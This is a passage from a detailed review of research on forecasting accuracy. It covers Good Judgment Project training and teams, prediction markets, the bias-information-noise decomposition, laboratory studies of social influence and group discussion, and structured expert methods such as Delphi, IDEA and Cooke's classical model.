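Extra effort can't explain all of the benefit of training. In the first and third seasons, trained people updated their forecasts more often, and this accounted for part of their advantage. There was no significant effect of this kind in the second or fourth season. In the fourth, trained people reported spending 3.7 hours a week on forecasting and explaining their forecasts, compared with 4.1 for the control group.

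The requirement of more than 30 questions may also have biased the comparison by excluding more of the trained people, who attempted fewer questions in the first season. The analysis included 119 people with probability training, 113 with scenario training and 152 with none. If those excluded were the less committed trainees, the comparison would overstate the benefit of training. However, Mellers and colleagues also found a benefit in the larger first-season sample, so this is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

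It is less clear which lessons mattered. Probability training was more effective than scenario training in the larger sample, but Chang and colleagues found no difference between them. Almost any sensible course that makes people question their first impressions might therefore help. The strongest evidence for a particular lesson is the link described earlier between accuracy and the use of comparison classes in trained forecasters' explanations.

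Forecasts whose explanations used the political principles were not more accurate, and those whose explanations mentioned other perspectives or reviews of past mistakes were less accurate. Chang and colleagues suggest that people usually review a forecast after it has gone wrong, which would explain the result for reviews. Forecasters chose which principles to mention, so these comparisons don't show how dropping a lesson from a course would affect accuracy.

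### What the team treatment included

The project taught team members to hold each other to high standards of evidence, explain their forecasts, criticise constructively and build an effective team. Members could post news, share their reasoning and challenge each other's views. They could also tell teammates their forecasts, although the website did not display these systematically.

Teams also changed people's incentives. Everyone could see their own score and the best scores in their condition, and team members also saw how their team ranked. A member who stopped following the news could let down people she knew. The researchers ranked teams by their median score, rather than the mean, to encourage harmony.

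The experiment shows that this combination made people more accurate, but it doesn't isolate the effect of discussion. That would require another group with the same instruction, team rankings and sense of obligation, but no way to exchange reasons.

Mellers and colleagues found in their 2015 analysis that people in teams spent longer on questions before forecasting and updated their forecasts more often. In their statistical model, these habits account for about a third of the relationship between team membership and accuracy. The rest could reflect better information and arguments, or effort that the website didn't record, such as reading the news elsewhere. The project randomly assigned team membership but not habits, so the one-third figure is only a rough guide to how much of the improvement the habits caused.

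### Do teams also produce a better combined forecast?

All of these results concern individual forecasts, so they don't show whether a team's average beats the average of equally many independent people.

Kokotajlo quotes Tetlock as saying that teams were 23% more accurate than individuals on average, but beat "the wisdom of the crowd" by only about 10%. If the crowd was an average of people working alone, combining their forecasts removed more than half of the teams' advantage. The quoted figures don't include group sizes or the method of averaging. Tetlock and colleagues also report a gain of about 10%, mentioned earlier, but that was over people working alone. The quoted figures suggest that teams have a smaller advantage over combined forecasts than over individuals, but don't establish its size.

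Teams and prediction markets can only be compared on their combined forecasts, because a market produces a price and no Brier score for each trader. Atanasov, Rescober and colleagues (2017) made this comparison in *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds*, with more than 2,400 people and 261 questions over two seasons. The project randomly assigned people to trade in a market or to give probabilities in a "prediction poll", where they worked either independently or in a team. The markets matched buyers with sellers willing to accept their price.

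Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of poll forecasts in both seasons. When the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the combined probability to correct its calibration, team polls were more accurate than the markets. Polls had their largest advantage early in long-running questions.

The method matters so much partly because of how it treats old forecasts. Suppose ten people have forecast an event. Three see new evidence and move to 85%, while the other seven haven't updated their forecasts of 40% from a month ago. The simple average is 53.5%, which would score 0.43 if the event happens. A formula that excludes the old forecasts gives 85%, which would score 0.045. In a market, the three active people could push up the price by buying, even if the other seven had stopped paying attention.

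This also helps explain another of Tetlock's figures that Kokotajlo quotes, that prediction markets beat ordinary teams by about 20%. A market can beat the simple average of a team's forecasts and still be less accurate than a better combination of them. According to Mellers and colleagues, the project's winning method also gave less weight to older forecasts and moved the combined probability closer to 0% or 100%.

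The success of team polls suggests that collaboration can still help after statistical aggregation. But the fact that they beat markets doesn't isolate the benefit of collaboration, because the two systems differed in how people expressed their views, what they competed for and how the researchers combined the results. A direct test would compare team polls with independent polls of the same number of people, using the best formula for each. Using one formula for both could be unfair because, as explained earlier, forecasts from people who have exchanged information usually need less extremising.

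### Bias, information and noise

Mellers and colleagues found that, in both seasons, team members were better at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. They reported better calibration from teamwork only in the second season. Forecasters can get better at distinguishing such events by finding better evidence or by using the same evidence more reliably. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) presents a statistical model for separating these two effects.

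The BIN model divides forecasting error into bias, information and noise. Bias is a consistent tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is how much of the predictive evidence a forecaster uses, so the error comes from the evidence they don't use. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome, such as giving a higher probability after reading an alarming but irrelevant article.

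Bias, information and noise leave different patterns in the data. A biased group's forecasts are too high or too low on average. A well-informed group gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A noisy group's forecasts vary a lot, and much of that variation is unrelated to what happens.

A simplified version shows how the parts add up. Let p be the probability that a forecaster's evidence supports. She reports p plus a constant bias b and random noise with variance v that is unrelated to the evidence or the outcome. On the 0 to 2 scale, her expected Brier score is

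2 × average of p(1 − p) + 2b² + 2v.

The first term is the uncertainty that her evidence leaves unresolved. Suppose she forecasts 100 questions, and her evidence supports 60% on 40 of them and 10% on the other 60. If she reported those probabilities, her expected score would be 0.30. But she always adds 10 percentage points, which adds 0.02 to her score. She is also inconsistent, and each forecast is equally likely to be 15 points higher or 15 points lower than it would otherwise be. That adds 0.045, for a total of 0.365.

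Better evidence would reduce the first term. If it supported forecasts of 75% on the 40 questions and 0% on the rest, that term would fall from 0.30 to 0.15. Averaging the forecasts of ten people with the same evidence and bias but independent noise would reduce the noise term from 0.045 to 0.0045, without correcting the bias or supplying the missing evidence.

The researchers applied the full model to training, teamwork and the selection of top forecasters. *Bias, Information, Noise* reports that noise reduction played "a surprisingly consistent role" in all three. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, Mellers and Satopää discussed their finding that noise mattered much more than expected.

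According to Entropic Thoughts' *Forecasting Accuracy*, a blogger's summary of the paper, training reduced noise slightly, whether the outcome was near or distant. Teamwork reduced noise a lot, gave people better information when the outcome was near, and reduced bias when it was further away.

The importance of noise reduction in training is surprising, because the course warned people about specific biases. But a checklist could reduce noise by making people approach each question the same way. Someone who always starts with comparable cases will be less influenced by the news she happened to read that morning.

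The result makes it more important to compare combined forecasts when evaluating teams. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) applied the same model to methods of combining forecasts and found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise. Prediction markets and more complex formulas also reduced bias and made better use of information.

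Teamwork and averaging therefore seem to remove much of the same error. If discussion removes noise that averaging would have removed anyway, team members will be more accurate, but their combined forecast may hardly improve. Teamwork's other benefits are better information about near events and less bias about distant ones, and these are more likely to improve the combined forecast. Removing noise can improve it too if forecasters share the noise, for example if they all overreact to the same headline until a teammate points it out.

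### Why some teams did better than others

The average effect of teamwork hides differences between teams. Horowitz and colleagues also analysed what team members wrote to each other, using a statistical method that identifies recurring topics in text. They found that teams that cooperated more made more accurate forecasts. They recommend that teams share information, reason in ways that guard against bias and hear everyone's perspective.

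Mellers and colleagues found a similar pattern among individuals in the first two seasons. Team members who wrote more comments had lower Brier scores, with correlations of −0.19 and −0.22. These correlations compare people rather than teams, so they can't show that a team that writes more comments would be more accurate.

Neither finding shows that cooperation or commenting caused the improvement. The project randomly assigned people to work in teams, but it didn't randomly assign some teams to cooperate more. Keen members may comment more and follow the news more closely, and success may make a team friendlier. An organisation could test this by giving some teams a rule, such as asking everyone to post one reason against the group's current view, and comparing their later forecasts with other teams' forecasts.

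Some forecasters have adopted a version of that rule. A superforecaster told Kokotajlo that people on superforecaster forums commonly appoint a "red team" to argue against the consensus. This is a sensible precaution against agreement for its own sake, but the evidence here is one person's account rather than an experiment.

### Do teammates make the same mistakes?

Cooperation can make forecasters' errors more similar as well as smaller. Beaumaster and Schrater measured this with Good Judgment Project data in a study of mistakes shared among people and AI systems. Their full forecasting data cover 6,608 people and 497 questions, and the comparison of teammates covers 1,894 people in 281 teams.

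Forecasters often made the same mistakes even when the researchers ignored teams, because some questions were hard for everyone. Three forecasters were all wrong on the same question about 2.7 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent. Among the most accurate tenth of forecasters, all three were wrong on 2.95% of questions, compared with an expected 0.15%. By this measure, three of these forecasters protected against error only as well as about 1.6 independent ones.

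Beaumaster and Schrater compared teammates with people from different teams in the same year, adjusting for each question's difficulty and each person's accuracy to isolate the effect of sharing a team. Two teammates were both wrong 1.15 times as often as two people from different teams (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.20). Three teammates were all wrong 1.21 times as often (1.11 to 1.41).

People who had taken the same training did not share more errors than people with different training (ratio 1.00, interval 0.996 to 1.006). A short course in general principles therefore seems less likely to produce shared errors than discussion among teammates. Trained people may all start with a comparison class but choose different ones, whereas teammates may read the same article and hear the same interpretation of it.

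Beaumaster and Schrater caution that team membership may not have been random. In the first two seasons, the project randomly assigned ordinary forecasters to the team condition, but it may not have assigned them randomly to particular teams, and it chose the elite teams by past accuracy. If people with similar knowledge ended up together, they could have made the same mistakes without influencing each other. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it needs confirmation on new data.

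The increase is fairly small. Suppose each forecaster is wrong on 25% of questions, and two people from different teams are both wrong on 10%. The correlation between their errors is 0.2. If two teammates are both wrong 1.15 times as often, on 11.5% of questions, the correlation is 0.28.

Even a rise of this size can offset much of the benefit of teamwork. If the correlation between errors rose from 0.2 to 0.28 in the earlier example of twelve forecasters, discussion would have to reduce each person's error variance by at least 22% to keep their average equally accurate. In the Good Judgment Project, team members' Brier scores were 17% to 20% lower than those of people working alone. The percentage difference in avoidable error must have been larger, because part of every score reflects uncertainty that no forecaster could remove. On these rough figures, a team's average forecast could be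 moderately more accurate than the average forecast of people working alone, but by much less than the individual scores suggest.

Averaging across several separate teams would preserve more of the gain. The Good Judgment Project had many teams, so shared mistakes may have affected its combined forecasts less than they would affect the forecast of an organisation with only one team.

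## Laboratory experiments on discussion and social influence

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of discussion, which the Good Judgment Project's experiment couldn't, because researchers can change one feature at a time, such as whether people see each other's answers or whether they talk. Researchers usually ask participants to estimate numbers that the researchers can look up, such as the length of a border, and score the answers immediately. They also tend to collect each person's answer before any contact, so they can compare a group's final answer with the average of its members' independent estimates.

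### Seeing other people's estimates

The best-known experiment of this kind, reported in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011), tested 144 students at ETH Zurich in 12 sessions of 12. Each student sat in an isolated cubicle and answered six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. They answered each question five times in a row and earned up to 1.40 Swiss francs for each answer, depending on how close it was.

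For two of the questions, students saw only their own previous answer before answering again. For two others, they also saw the group's average, and for the remaining two they saw everyone's individual estimates. The researchers randomised the order of the questions and the conditions. Students never spoke to each other and earned nothing for agreeing, so the experiment tests only the effect of seeing other people's estimates.

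When students in an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues saw other people's estimates, their own estimates became much less diverse, but the error of the group's average did not change significantly. The students also became more confident. The researchers concluded that even mild social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowds.

They also measured how central the correct answer was among the group's 12 estimates. A group scored 6 if the correct answer lay between the sixth and seventh highest estimates, and 0 if it lay outside the whole range. Seeing other people's estimates lowered this score by about one point, meaning the correct answer was closer to the edge of the group's estimates.

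### Was the group really worse off?

These changes can occur even when nobody's estimate gets worse. Suppose the correct answer is 120 and three people say 80, 110 and 140. After seeing each other's answers, they change to 105, 110 and 115. Their average is 110 both times. Two of them are now much closer to the correct answer and the third is no further away, but the range of their answers no longer includes it.

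Becker makes this objection in a doctoral thesis, *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (2018). It relies on the identity introduced earlier, that the squared error of a group's average equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. If the variance falls and the group's error stays the same, the average individual error must have fallen. Becker reports that Farrell's 2011 reanalysis of the Zurich data confirmed this, and that other researchers later replicated the finding. Some of the students' extra confidence may therefore have been justified.

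The narrower range still matters to anyone who judges uncertainty by how much estimates differ. A minister who hears 105, 110 and 115 from three advisers might rule out 120, not knowing that they had discussed their estimates with each other. She could avoid this by collecting the estimates before the advisers talk.

Becker also argues that the experiment was too small to detect a modest improvement in the group's average. His simulations, based on the published data, suggest that chance could explain why Lorenz and colleagues didn't find one.

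The result also depends on the type of average. Switzerland's population density was 184 people per square kilometre, but a few students guessed so high that the ordinary average of first estimates was 2,644. Lorenz and colleagues therefore measured group accuracy with the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the estimates and so reduces the influence of huge guesses. The geometric mean of the first estimates was 132.

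However, the students who were shown an average saw the arithmetic mean, which was too high on every question. The geometric mean was too low, so students who moved towards the arithmetic mean also pulled the geometric mean towards the truth. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that the group's error fell slightly for this reason. This small gain is not evidence that the students learned from each other, because different questions might have produced a loss.

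Showing people every estimate instead of an average may make little difference to their accuracy. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (Jayles, Sire and Kurvers, 2021) compared the two and found similar improvements.

### Who sees whose estimates

In *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) tested whether the effect of seeing other people's estimates depends on who sees whom. They recruited 1,360 people online and randomly assigned them to networks or control groups of 40. Participants estimated numbers from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food or the percentage of a crowd wearing hats.

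Everyone first answered alone. People in networks then saw the average answer of those they were connected to, answered again, saw the updated average and gave a final answer. They had a minute for each answer, and a cash prize depended on the accuracy of the last one. In decentralised networks, everyone had the same number of connections, while in centralised networks one randomly chosen person had far more than anyone else. Participants didn't know which kind of network they were in. People in the control groups answered three times without seeing anyone else's answers.

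Becker's thesis gives the results for 13 networks of each type and eight control groups. The table shows how the error of each group's average and median changed between the first and last answers.

| Condition | Change in error of the mean | Change in error of the median |
|---|---|---|
| Control groups | No significant change | No significant change |
| Decentralised networks | −10% | −12% |
| Centralised, central person's estimate pulled the group towards the truth | −43% | −48% |
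| Centralised, central person's estimate pulled the group away from the truth | +19% | +32% |

In the decentralised networks, the spread of estimates fell by 43%, so people converged much as the Zurich students had. But the group's average became more accurate, and average individual error fell by 23%. In the control groups, individual error fell by only 3%, so a second chance to think doesn't explain the improvement.

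If everyone moved towards the average by the same proportion, the average itself would stay where it was. Becker explains the improvement with a model in which each person's new estimate is

a × own estimate + (1 − a) × average estimate of connections,

where a is the weight she gives to her own opinion. Suppose the correct answer is 100. Rosa says 90 and gives her own estimate a weight of 0.8, while Sam says 60 and gives his a weight of 0.5. Rosa moves to 84 and Sam to 75, so their average rises from 75 to 79.5. The group's average improves because the more accurate person gives less ground.

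Participants behaved in roughly this way. People with larger initial errors tended to revise their estimates more (a correlation of 0.41), and the correlation was still 0.25 after Becker adjusted for how far each person had started from the average of their connections. Decentralised groups in which this pattern was stronger also improved more.

The centralised networks did not reliably improve overall. Their averages moved towards the central person's estimate, with a correlation of 0.92 between how far her first estimate was from the group's average and how far that average then moved. The opposite signs in the last two rows of the table are nearly guaranteed, because Becker sorted the cases by whether the central person pulled the group towards or away from the truth. The size of the changes is more informative, because it shows that one person chosen at random could greatly alter the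 accuracy of a group of 40.

A centralised network can form even when everyone has an equal chance to speak. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* notes that discussion can concentrate influence because some people are more talkative or persuasive than others.

Decentralised networks aren't always better, however. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect of centralisation depends on how the first estimates are distributed. The Zurich data may explain this, because the ordinary average there was closer to the truth than an individual's first estimate only 21% of the time. A group that followed one random member would therefore often have done better than one that converged on its average. In a simulation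 reported in *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), the benefit of social influence similarly depended on the crowd's initial diversity and accuracy.

People can learn from each other's estimates even when they disagree politically. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Becker and others in which social influence increased accuracy and reduced polarisation despite people's political biases.

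### Individuals gain more reliably than groups

The earlier theory implied that discussion could improve individual estimates while making their average worse. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* also tests this with data from six experiments. People saw each other's estimates in three of them, used text chat in two, and talked face to face in one. Groups answered questions 2,236 times in total, and members' estimates became more similar in 90% of these cases.

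In those cases, the change in average individual squared error was better than the change in the group's squared error by about 0.64 times the initial variance of the estimates. Suppose the variance is 100 and the squared error of the group's average estimate is 50, so the average individual squared error is 150. If discussion raises the group's error to 80 and lowers the variance to 36, the average individual error falls to 116. This is a 23% decrease in individual error, despite a 60% increase in the group's error.

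The most accurate members can also become less accurate. In the earlier example, Rosa's error grew from 10 to 16 while Sam's fell from 40 to 25. She should still have given Sam's estimate some weight, because even a poor estimate usually contains some information. If an expert's estimate and the group's average are both unbiased and have independent errors, with variances of 1 and 4, the expert minimizes her error variance by giving her own estimate a weight of 0.8 and the group's a weight of 0.2. This reduces her error variance to 0.8, while an equal split would raise it to 1.25.

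Individuals can get much of their improvement in accuracy from a single exchange of estimates. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six estimated proportions over three rounds. Their median error, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after they first saw other people's estimates, and to 9.8 in the third round.

### Small groups that talk

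In most of these experiments, people exchanged numbers without giving reasons. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017; final version 2018) tested face-to-face discussion at a TEDx event in Buenos Aires with an audience of 5,180.

A speaker read out eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, and people had 20 seconds to write down each answer. They then formed groups of five, and another person recorded each group's answers without joining the discussion. The groups discussed four of the questions and had one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

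Averaging the agreed answers of four groups of five gave 49% less error than averaging the first estimates of 1,400 people. But the agreed answers of one or two groups were not significantly better than the average of the same people's first estimates. The result therefore supports averaging across several discussion groups more than relying on one.

A numerical example shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the average of five independent estimates has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, so its expected squared error is 13 (3² + 4). Suppose also that discussion halves the bias to 1.5 but makes groups differ more from each other, raising the variance to 10. One group's agreed answer then has an expected squared error of 12.25, only slightly below 13. Averaging the answers of four such groups reduces the error to 4.75, because the variance falls to 2.5. Averaging independent estimates cannot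 reduce it below 9, however many people take part, because they all share the original bias.

Navajas and colleagues found that the groups' agreed answers were less biased than the average of their members' first estimates, although the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.03). After the discussions, estimates within each group were closer together, but the groups' averages were further apart.

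After discussion, the errors in people's individual answers were 31% smaller than before. Averaging these revised answers was generally more accurate than averaging the answers the groups agreed on, although this varied by question. The average's error was a further 26% smaller when each revised answer came from a different group than when the same number came from complete groups. An organisation could therefore let several small groups talk separately, then ask everyone for a private answer and average the results.

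The questions that people answered twice without discussing provide a control. Averaging the second answers to these questions instead of the first reduced error by less than 3%, so extra thinking time explains little of the benefit of discussion.

The researchers also tested whether groups were just combining their first estimates by a rule. They tried seven rules, including taking the mean, taking the median and following the most confident person. Another came from *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, which proposes giving more weight to people who resist changing their minds. The groups' actual answers were more accurate than those any of the rules produced.

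Navajas and colleagues repeated the procedure in a laboratory with 100 students in 20 groups. The average of four groups' agreed answers was again more accurate than the average of all the audience's first estimates. When asked how they had reached agreement, the students gave their highest rating, 7.7 out of 10, to "We shared arguments and reasoned together". They gave fairly high ratings, between 6.0 and 6.9, to following whoever sounded most confident. These ratings are self-reported, and the students may prefer to think that they reasoned.

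Only 280 of a possible 946 groups at the event had complete data. Groups that filled in every form may have been more organised than most, but the missing groups can't easily explain the main result, because the researchers compared the same people before and after discussion. The laboratory experiment used the same questions, so the finding is based on four topics. The psychologist Tom Stafford, in *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, finds the result compelling but would like another team to replicate it.

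### Independent estimates before discussion

Navajas and colleagues had everyone write down an answer before talking, and other experiments suggest this matters. *The Contingent Wisdom of Dyads* (2018), by Minson, Mueller and Larrick, compares pairs' joint answers with the average of two independent estimates. When partners first answered separately, their joint answers were more accurate than the average on questions where the answer could be almost any size, because they caught each other's enormous mistakes. On questions with natural limits, the two methods were about equally accurate.

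Pairs who started talking without first making their own estimates did much worse on both kinds of question, because they considered a narrower range of answers. Suppose Ines thinks that 20% of a country's people live in its capital, and Jon thinks 60%. Averaging their estimates gives 40%. But if Ines speaks first, Jon may decide that 60% sounds silly and suggest 30% instead. They then settle on 25%, and Ines never learns that Jon's original estimate was 60%.

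In a 2013 reply to critics, two of the same researchers, Minson and Mueller, report results from an earlier experiment. Pairs who worked together from the start were wrong by an average of 40.4 percentage points, about 17% more than the 34.4-point error from averaging two people's independent estimates. Joint answers seem to contain less information than two people's opinions, though the critics had treated a pair's answer as containing both.

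Keeping answers anonymous may also help. Becker describes a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard in which people conformed less when they exchanged answers anonymously than when they could see each other. Some conformity remained, and part of it was probably sensible, because other people's answers are evidence about the truth. But anonymity can also hide who has relevant expertise. A team could reveal everyone's estimates and then discuss who knows what.

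### Are the confident members right?

People who sound sure tend to have more influence in a discussion. *Wise Teamwork* (Silver, Mellers and Tetlock, 2021) examined when this helps, in two laboratory studies with 211 teams and 969 face-to-face discussions. The teams estimated quantities such as distances, historical dates and stock prices. Participants nearly always expected discussion to improve their answers, but it sometimes produced better answers than averaging the members' independent answers and sometimes worse ones.

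Discussion tended to help groups more when their more confident members were also the more accurate ones. Silver and colleagues call this pattern collective confidence calibration. It differs from the calibration of probabilities because it concerns only how confidence and accuracy are related within a group. A team whose members are all overconfident can still have it if the least accurate members are the least confident.

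Suppose the correct answer is 100 and three people say 100, 130 and 160, an average of 130. If discussion leads the group to weight these answers 50%, 30% and 20%, in line with their accuracy, the group settles on 121. If the weights are reversed because the person who said 160 is the most confident, it settles on 139. Discussion can therefore make the group more or less accurate than the simple average, even when its members know the same things in both cases.

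The decentralised networks improved for a related reason, because people with more accurate estimates changed them less. The advice in Knowledge at Wharton's interview with Silver and Mellers is to build teams from self-aware people. However, the study measured how well confidence matched accuracy and didn't randomly assign it. Confidence may match accuracy better on questions where discussion would have helped anyway, for example because one member knows the answer and can explain it.

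An organisation can use past questions to check whether its more confident members tend to be more accurate. It should record confidence before discussion, because the Zurich students became more confident as their estimates converged.

### Results by type of task

Groups have their clearest advantage on problems whose answer a member can prove to the others once she has found it. Navajas and colleagues cite research in which groups beat even their best individual members at working out which letters stood for which numbers. They also cite a study in which students reached the right answer through discussion, although nobody in the group had known it beforehand. Averaging members' answers would be useless here, because wrong solutions to a puzzle don't average out to the right one.

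Even on these problems, groups can communicate too freely. Becker describes a model by Lazer and Friedman in which a highly connected group quickly copies a fairly good solution and stops looking for better ones. People who work separately for longer explore more possibilities.

When a group estimates a number, its members can average their guesses and also reason about the answer. They may work out part of the answer or notice that a guess is a thousand times too large, but they usually can't prove that their final number is correct. Discussion therefore helps most when it removes huge errors or a bias that members share. Navajas and colleagues limit their conclusion to general-knowledge questions on which people can easily judge whether the group's answer is correct.

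Correct answers are harder to demonstrate for forecasts of real events than for laboratory questions, because nobody can check the forecasts until later. Probabilities also have to be between 0 and 1, so a forecaster can't be wrong by a factor of a thousand, as someone estimating population density can. The evidence from pairs suggests that discussing probabilities after making independent estimates might do no better than averaging those estimates. Teams need another source of improvement, such as information that only one member has.

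Few of these experiments involved forecasting. The stock-price questions in *Wise Teamwork* were closer to forecasting than questions about history were, and Becker's thesis includes a second experiment on financial forecasts. Becker concludes from his two experiments that social influence can improve individual and group accuracy under the right conditions. The tournament is better evidence on political events, but it mostly compared individual scores. The laboratory studies compared combined answers, on questions that were easier to score.

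### From one-off estimates to long-running teams

Laboratory experiments probably understate how much information discussion can add. Strangers with one minute to discuss the price of oil can use only what they already remember, whereas a forecasting team has weeks to search for evidence and can divide up the reading. The advantage of Good Judgment teams grew as deadlines approached, which fits this explanation.

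Teammates can also learn over time whom to trust. After 50 resolved questions, they may know that Rosa is usually right about elections and that Sam always sounds certain. That could give more accurate members more influence. But a team may also learn to defer to its most senior member, which would make it more like a centralised network. The laboratory experiments don't show which is more common, because their groups broke up before members could build a reputation.

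Long-running teams may also lose the independence that made the Buenos Aires result possible. The groups there were made up of strangers who talked for a few minutes, and averaging the groups' answers worked well because different groups made different mistakes. Teams in one organisation may read the same briefings and talk to each other over lunch. In the Good Judgment Project, teammates shared somewhat more errors than people in different teams, so an organisation can't assume that its teams are as independent as the Buenos Aires groups.

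The laboratory findings about procedure are more likely to apply to teams whose members already know each other than the size of the gains is. Such a team can still narrow its range of answers by talking too early, and its confident members may not be accurate. It can easily test its own procedure by recording everyone's probability before and after each discussion, then comparing the accuracy of the average first and last forecasts once enough questions have resolved. News that arrives between the two forecasts will also improve the later ones, but holding the discussion on the same day as the first forecasts would largely remove that problem.

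## Expert panels with structured discussion

An organisation that needs a forecast about a new vaccine or a nuclear treaty usually has to ask a panel of specialists because it can't run a tournament. Researchers have designed several methods that set in advance how the specialists exchange views and how to combine their answers into one forecast.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert opinion without holding a meeting. It has four steps:

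1. Each expert answers the questions privately.
2. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary, usually the median and range of the answers and sometimes the reasons for them.
3. The experts revise their answers privately. The organiser may repeat the second and third steps until the answers stop changing much.
4. The organiser combines the final answers, often by taking the median.

Anonymity lets junior experts disagree with senior ones and anyone change their mind without embarrassment. If the experts see only each other's estimates, the combined answer is likely to improve only when the less accurate experts revise theirs more than the others do, as happened in Becker's decentralised networks.

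Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999) reviewed experiments on the Delphi method in *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*. Delphi groups beat the combined answers of people who had not interacted in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They also beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beat other structured methods.

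The comparison with people who had not interacted is more useful here, but a count of wins doesn't show how large the gains were. Many of the studies also gave students general-knowledge questions and very simple feedback. Rowe and Wright suggest that experts with better feedback might gain more. This is plausible because specialists have more private knowledge to share, but these experiments couldn't test it.

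### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds discussion to Delphi. Each person studies the question and gives a private estimate. The group then sees everyone's anonymous estimates and reasons, and discusses them. Afterwards each person privately gives a second estimate, and the organiser combines these mathematically, so nobody has to agree with the group. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* lists conservation, intelligence analysis and biosecurity among the fields that have used the protocol.

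Discussion seems to improve IDEA estimates. Hemming and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting Improved Quantitative Judgements Using the IDEA Protocol*, randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them to estimate 14 future facts about the Great Barrier Reef. Both individual and group judgments improved in the second round, after discussion. Part of the benefit came from clearing up ambiguous wording, which an organiser could also do by testing the questions beforehand. Comparing the two rounds also can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of a second chance to think.

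The protocol's largest application is the repliCATS project, in which groups judge whether published findings would replicate, meaning that repeating the study would show the same effect. *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation* (Fraser, Bush and colleagues, 2023) reports that the project assessed 3,000 claims from the social and behavioural sciences in 18 months.

To check the method's accuracy, the project used 25 claims that other researchers had already tried to replicate. At a workshop in Rotterdam, 25 people judged these claims in five groups of five (Wintle, Smith and colleagues, 2023, *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*). For each claim, participants had about 15 minutes to read it and make a first estimate, then about 15 minutes to discuss it. They gave a best estimate and the lowest and highest probabilities they considered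 plausible. The facilitators didn't know the outcomes, and they asked anyone confident of knowing one to stay out of the discussion of that claim.

The combined estimates were on the right side of 50% for 21 of the 25 claims (84%). Across all pairs of one claim that replicated and one that didn't, the panel gave the replicated claim a higher probability about 94% of the time.

Earlier projects made similar predictions using prediction markets and simple surveys of independent opinions. Wintle and colleagues summarise their results.

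| Studies to predict | Prediction market | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 71% | 58% |
| Psychology, a later project | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Nature* and *Science* | 86% | 86% |
| Experimental economics | 61% | 61% |

The repliCATS result is near the top of this range, but it doesn't show that discussion works better than a survey. With only 25 claims, 84% accuracy in the sample is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere between about 65% and 94%. The projects also used different claims, and some sets are easier to predict than others. In the economics project, 61% of the studies replicated, so predicting success every time would have been as accurate as both methods.

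Fraser and colleagues add that most participants were psychologists judging psychology papers, and that some may have known the outcomes, which were already public. A better test would be to have the same number of similar people judge the same claims alone, and then compare the two averages.

Experts can also share a bias that no method of combining their answers would remove. Wintle and colleagues describe a project in which experts predicted whether five cancer experiments would replicate. The experts expected success in 73% of their forecasts, but none of the five replicated.

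### Cooke's method

The American mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that weights experts by their performance on calibration questions. These are questions from the experts' own field whose answers the organiser knows or will soon learn. The method doesn't require discussion. For each quantity, an expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the low one and a 5% chance that it is above the high one.

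These three values create four ranges. If the expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true answers should fall below her lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above her highest value. Cooke measures the departure from this pattern with

2N × sum of s log(s/p),

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of answers that fell in a range, p is the share that should have, and the sum covers all four ranges. A standard statistical test then gives the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is her calibration score.

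Suppose two experts answer 20 questions. The true answers fall in the first expert's four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, exactly as expected, so her score is 1. They fall in the second expert's ranges 4, 6, 6 and 4 times. The formula gives about 12.4, and his score is 0.006. He was overconfident, because 8 of the 20 answers fell outside limits that should have excluded only two.

The organiser weights each expert by multiplying their calibration score by a measure of how narrow, and so how informative, their ranges are. An expert whose calibration score is below a cut-off gets no weight. Calibration usually affects the weights more than informativeness does, because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

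Testing a weighted combination of experts' judgments on the same questions that set the weights would make it look better than it is. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, therefore calculated weights from about 80% of each panel's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. Across 33 professional studies, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally in 26, on a measure that multiplies calibration by informativeness. When they used the same questions to set and test the weights, performance weighting won in 32.

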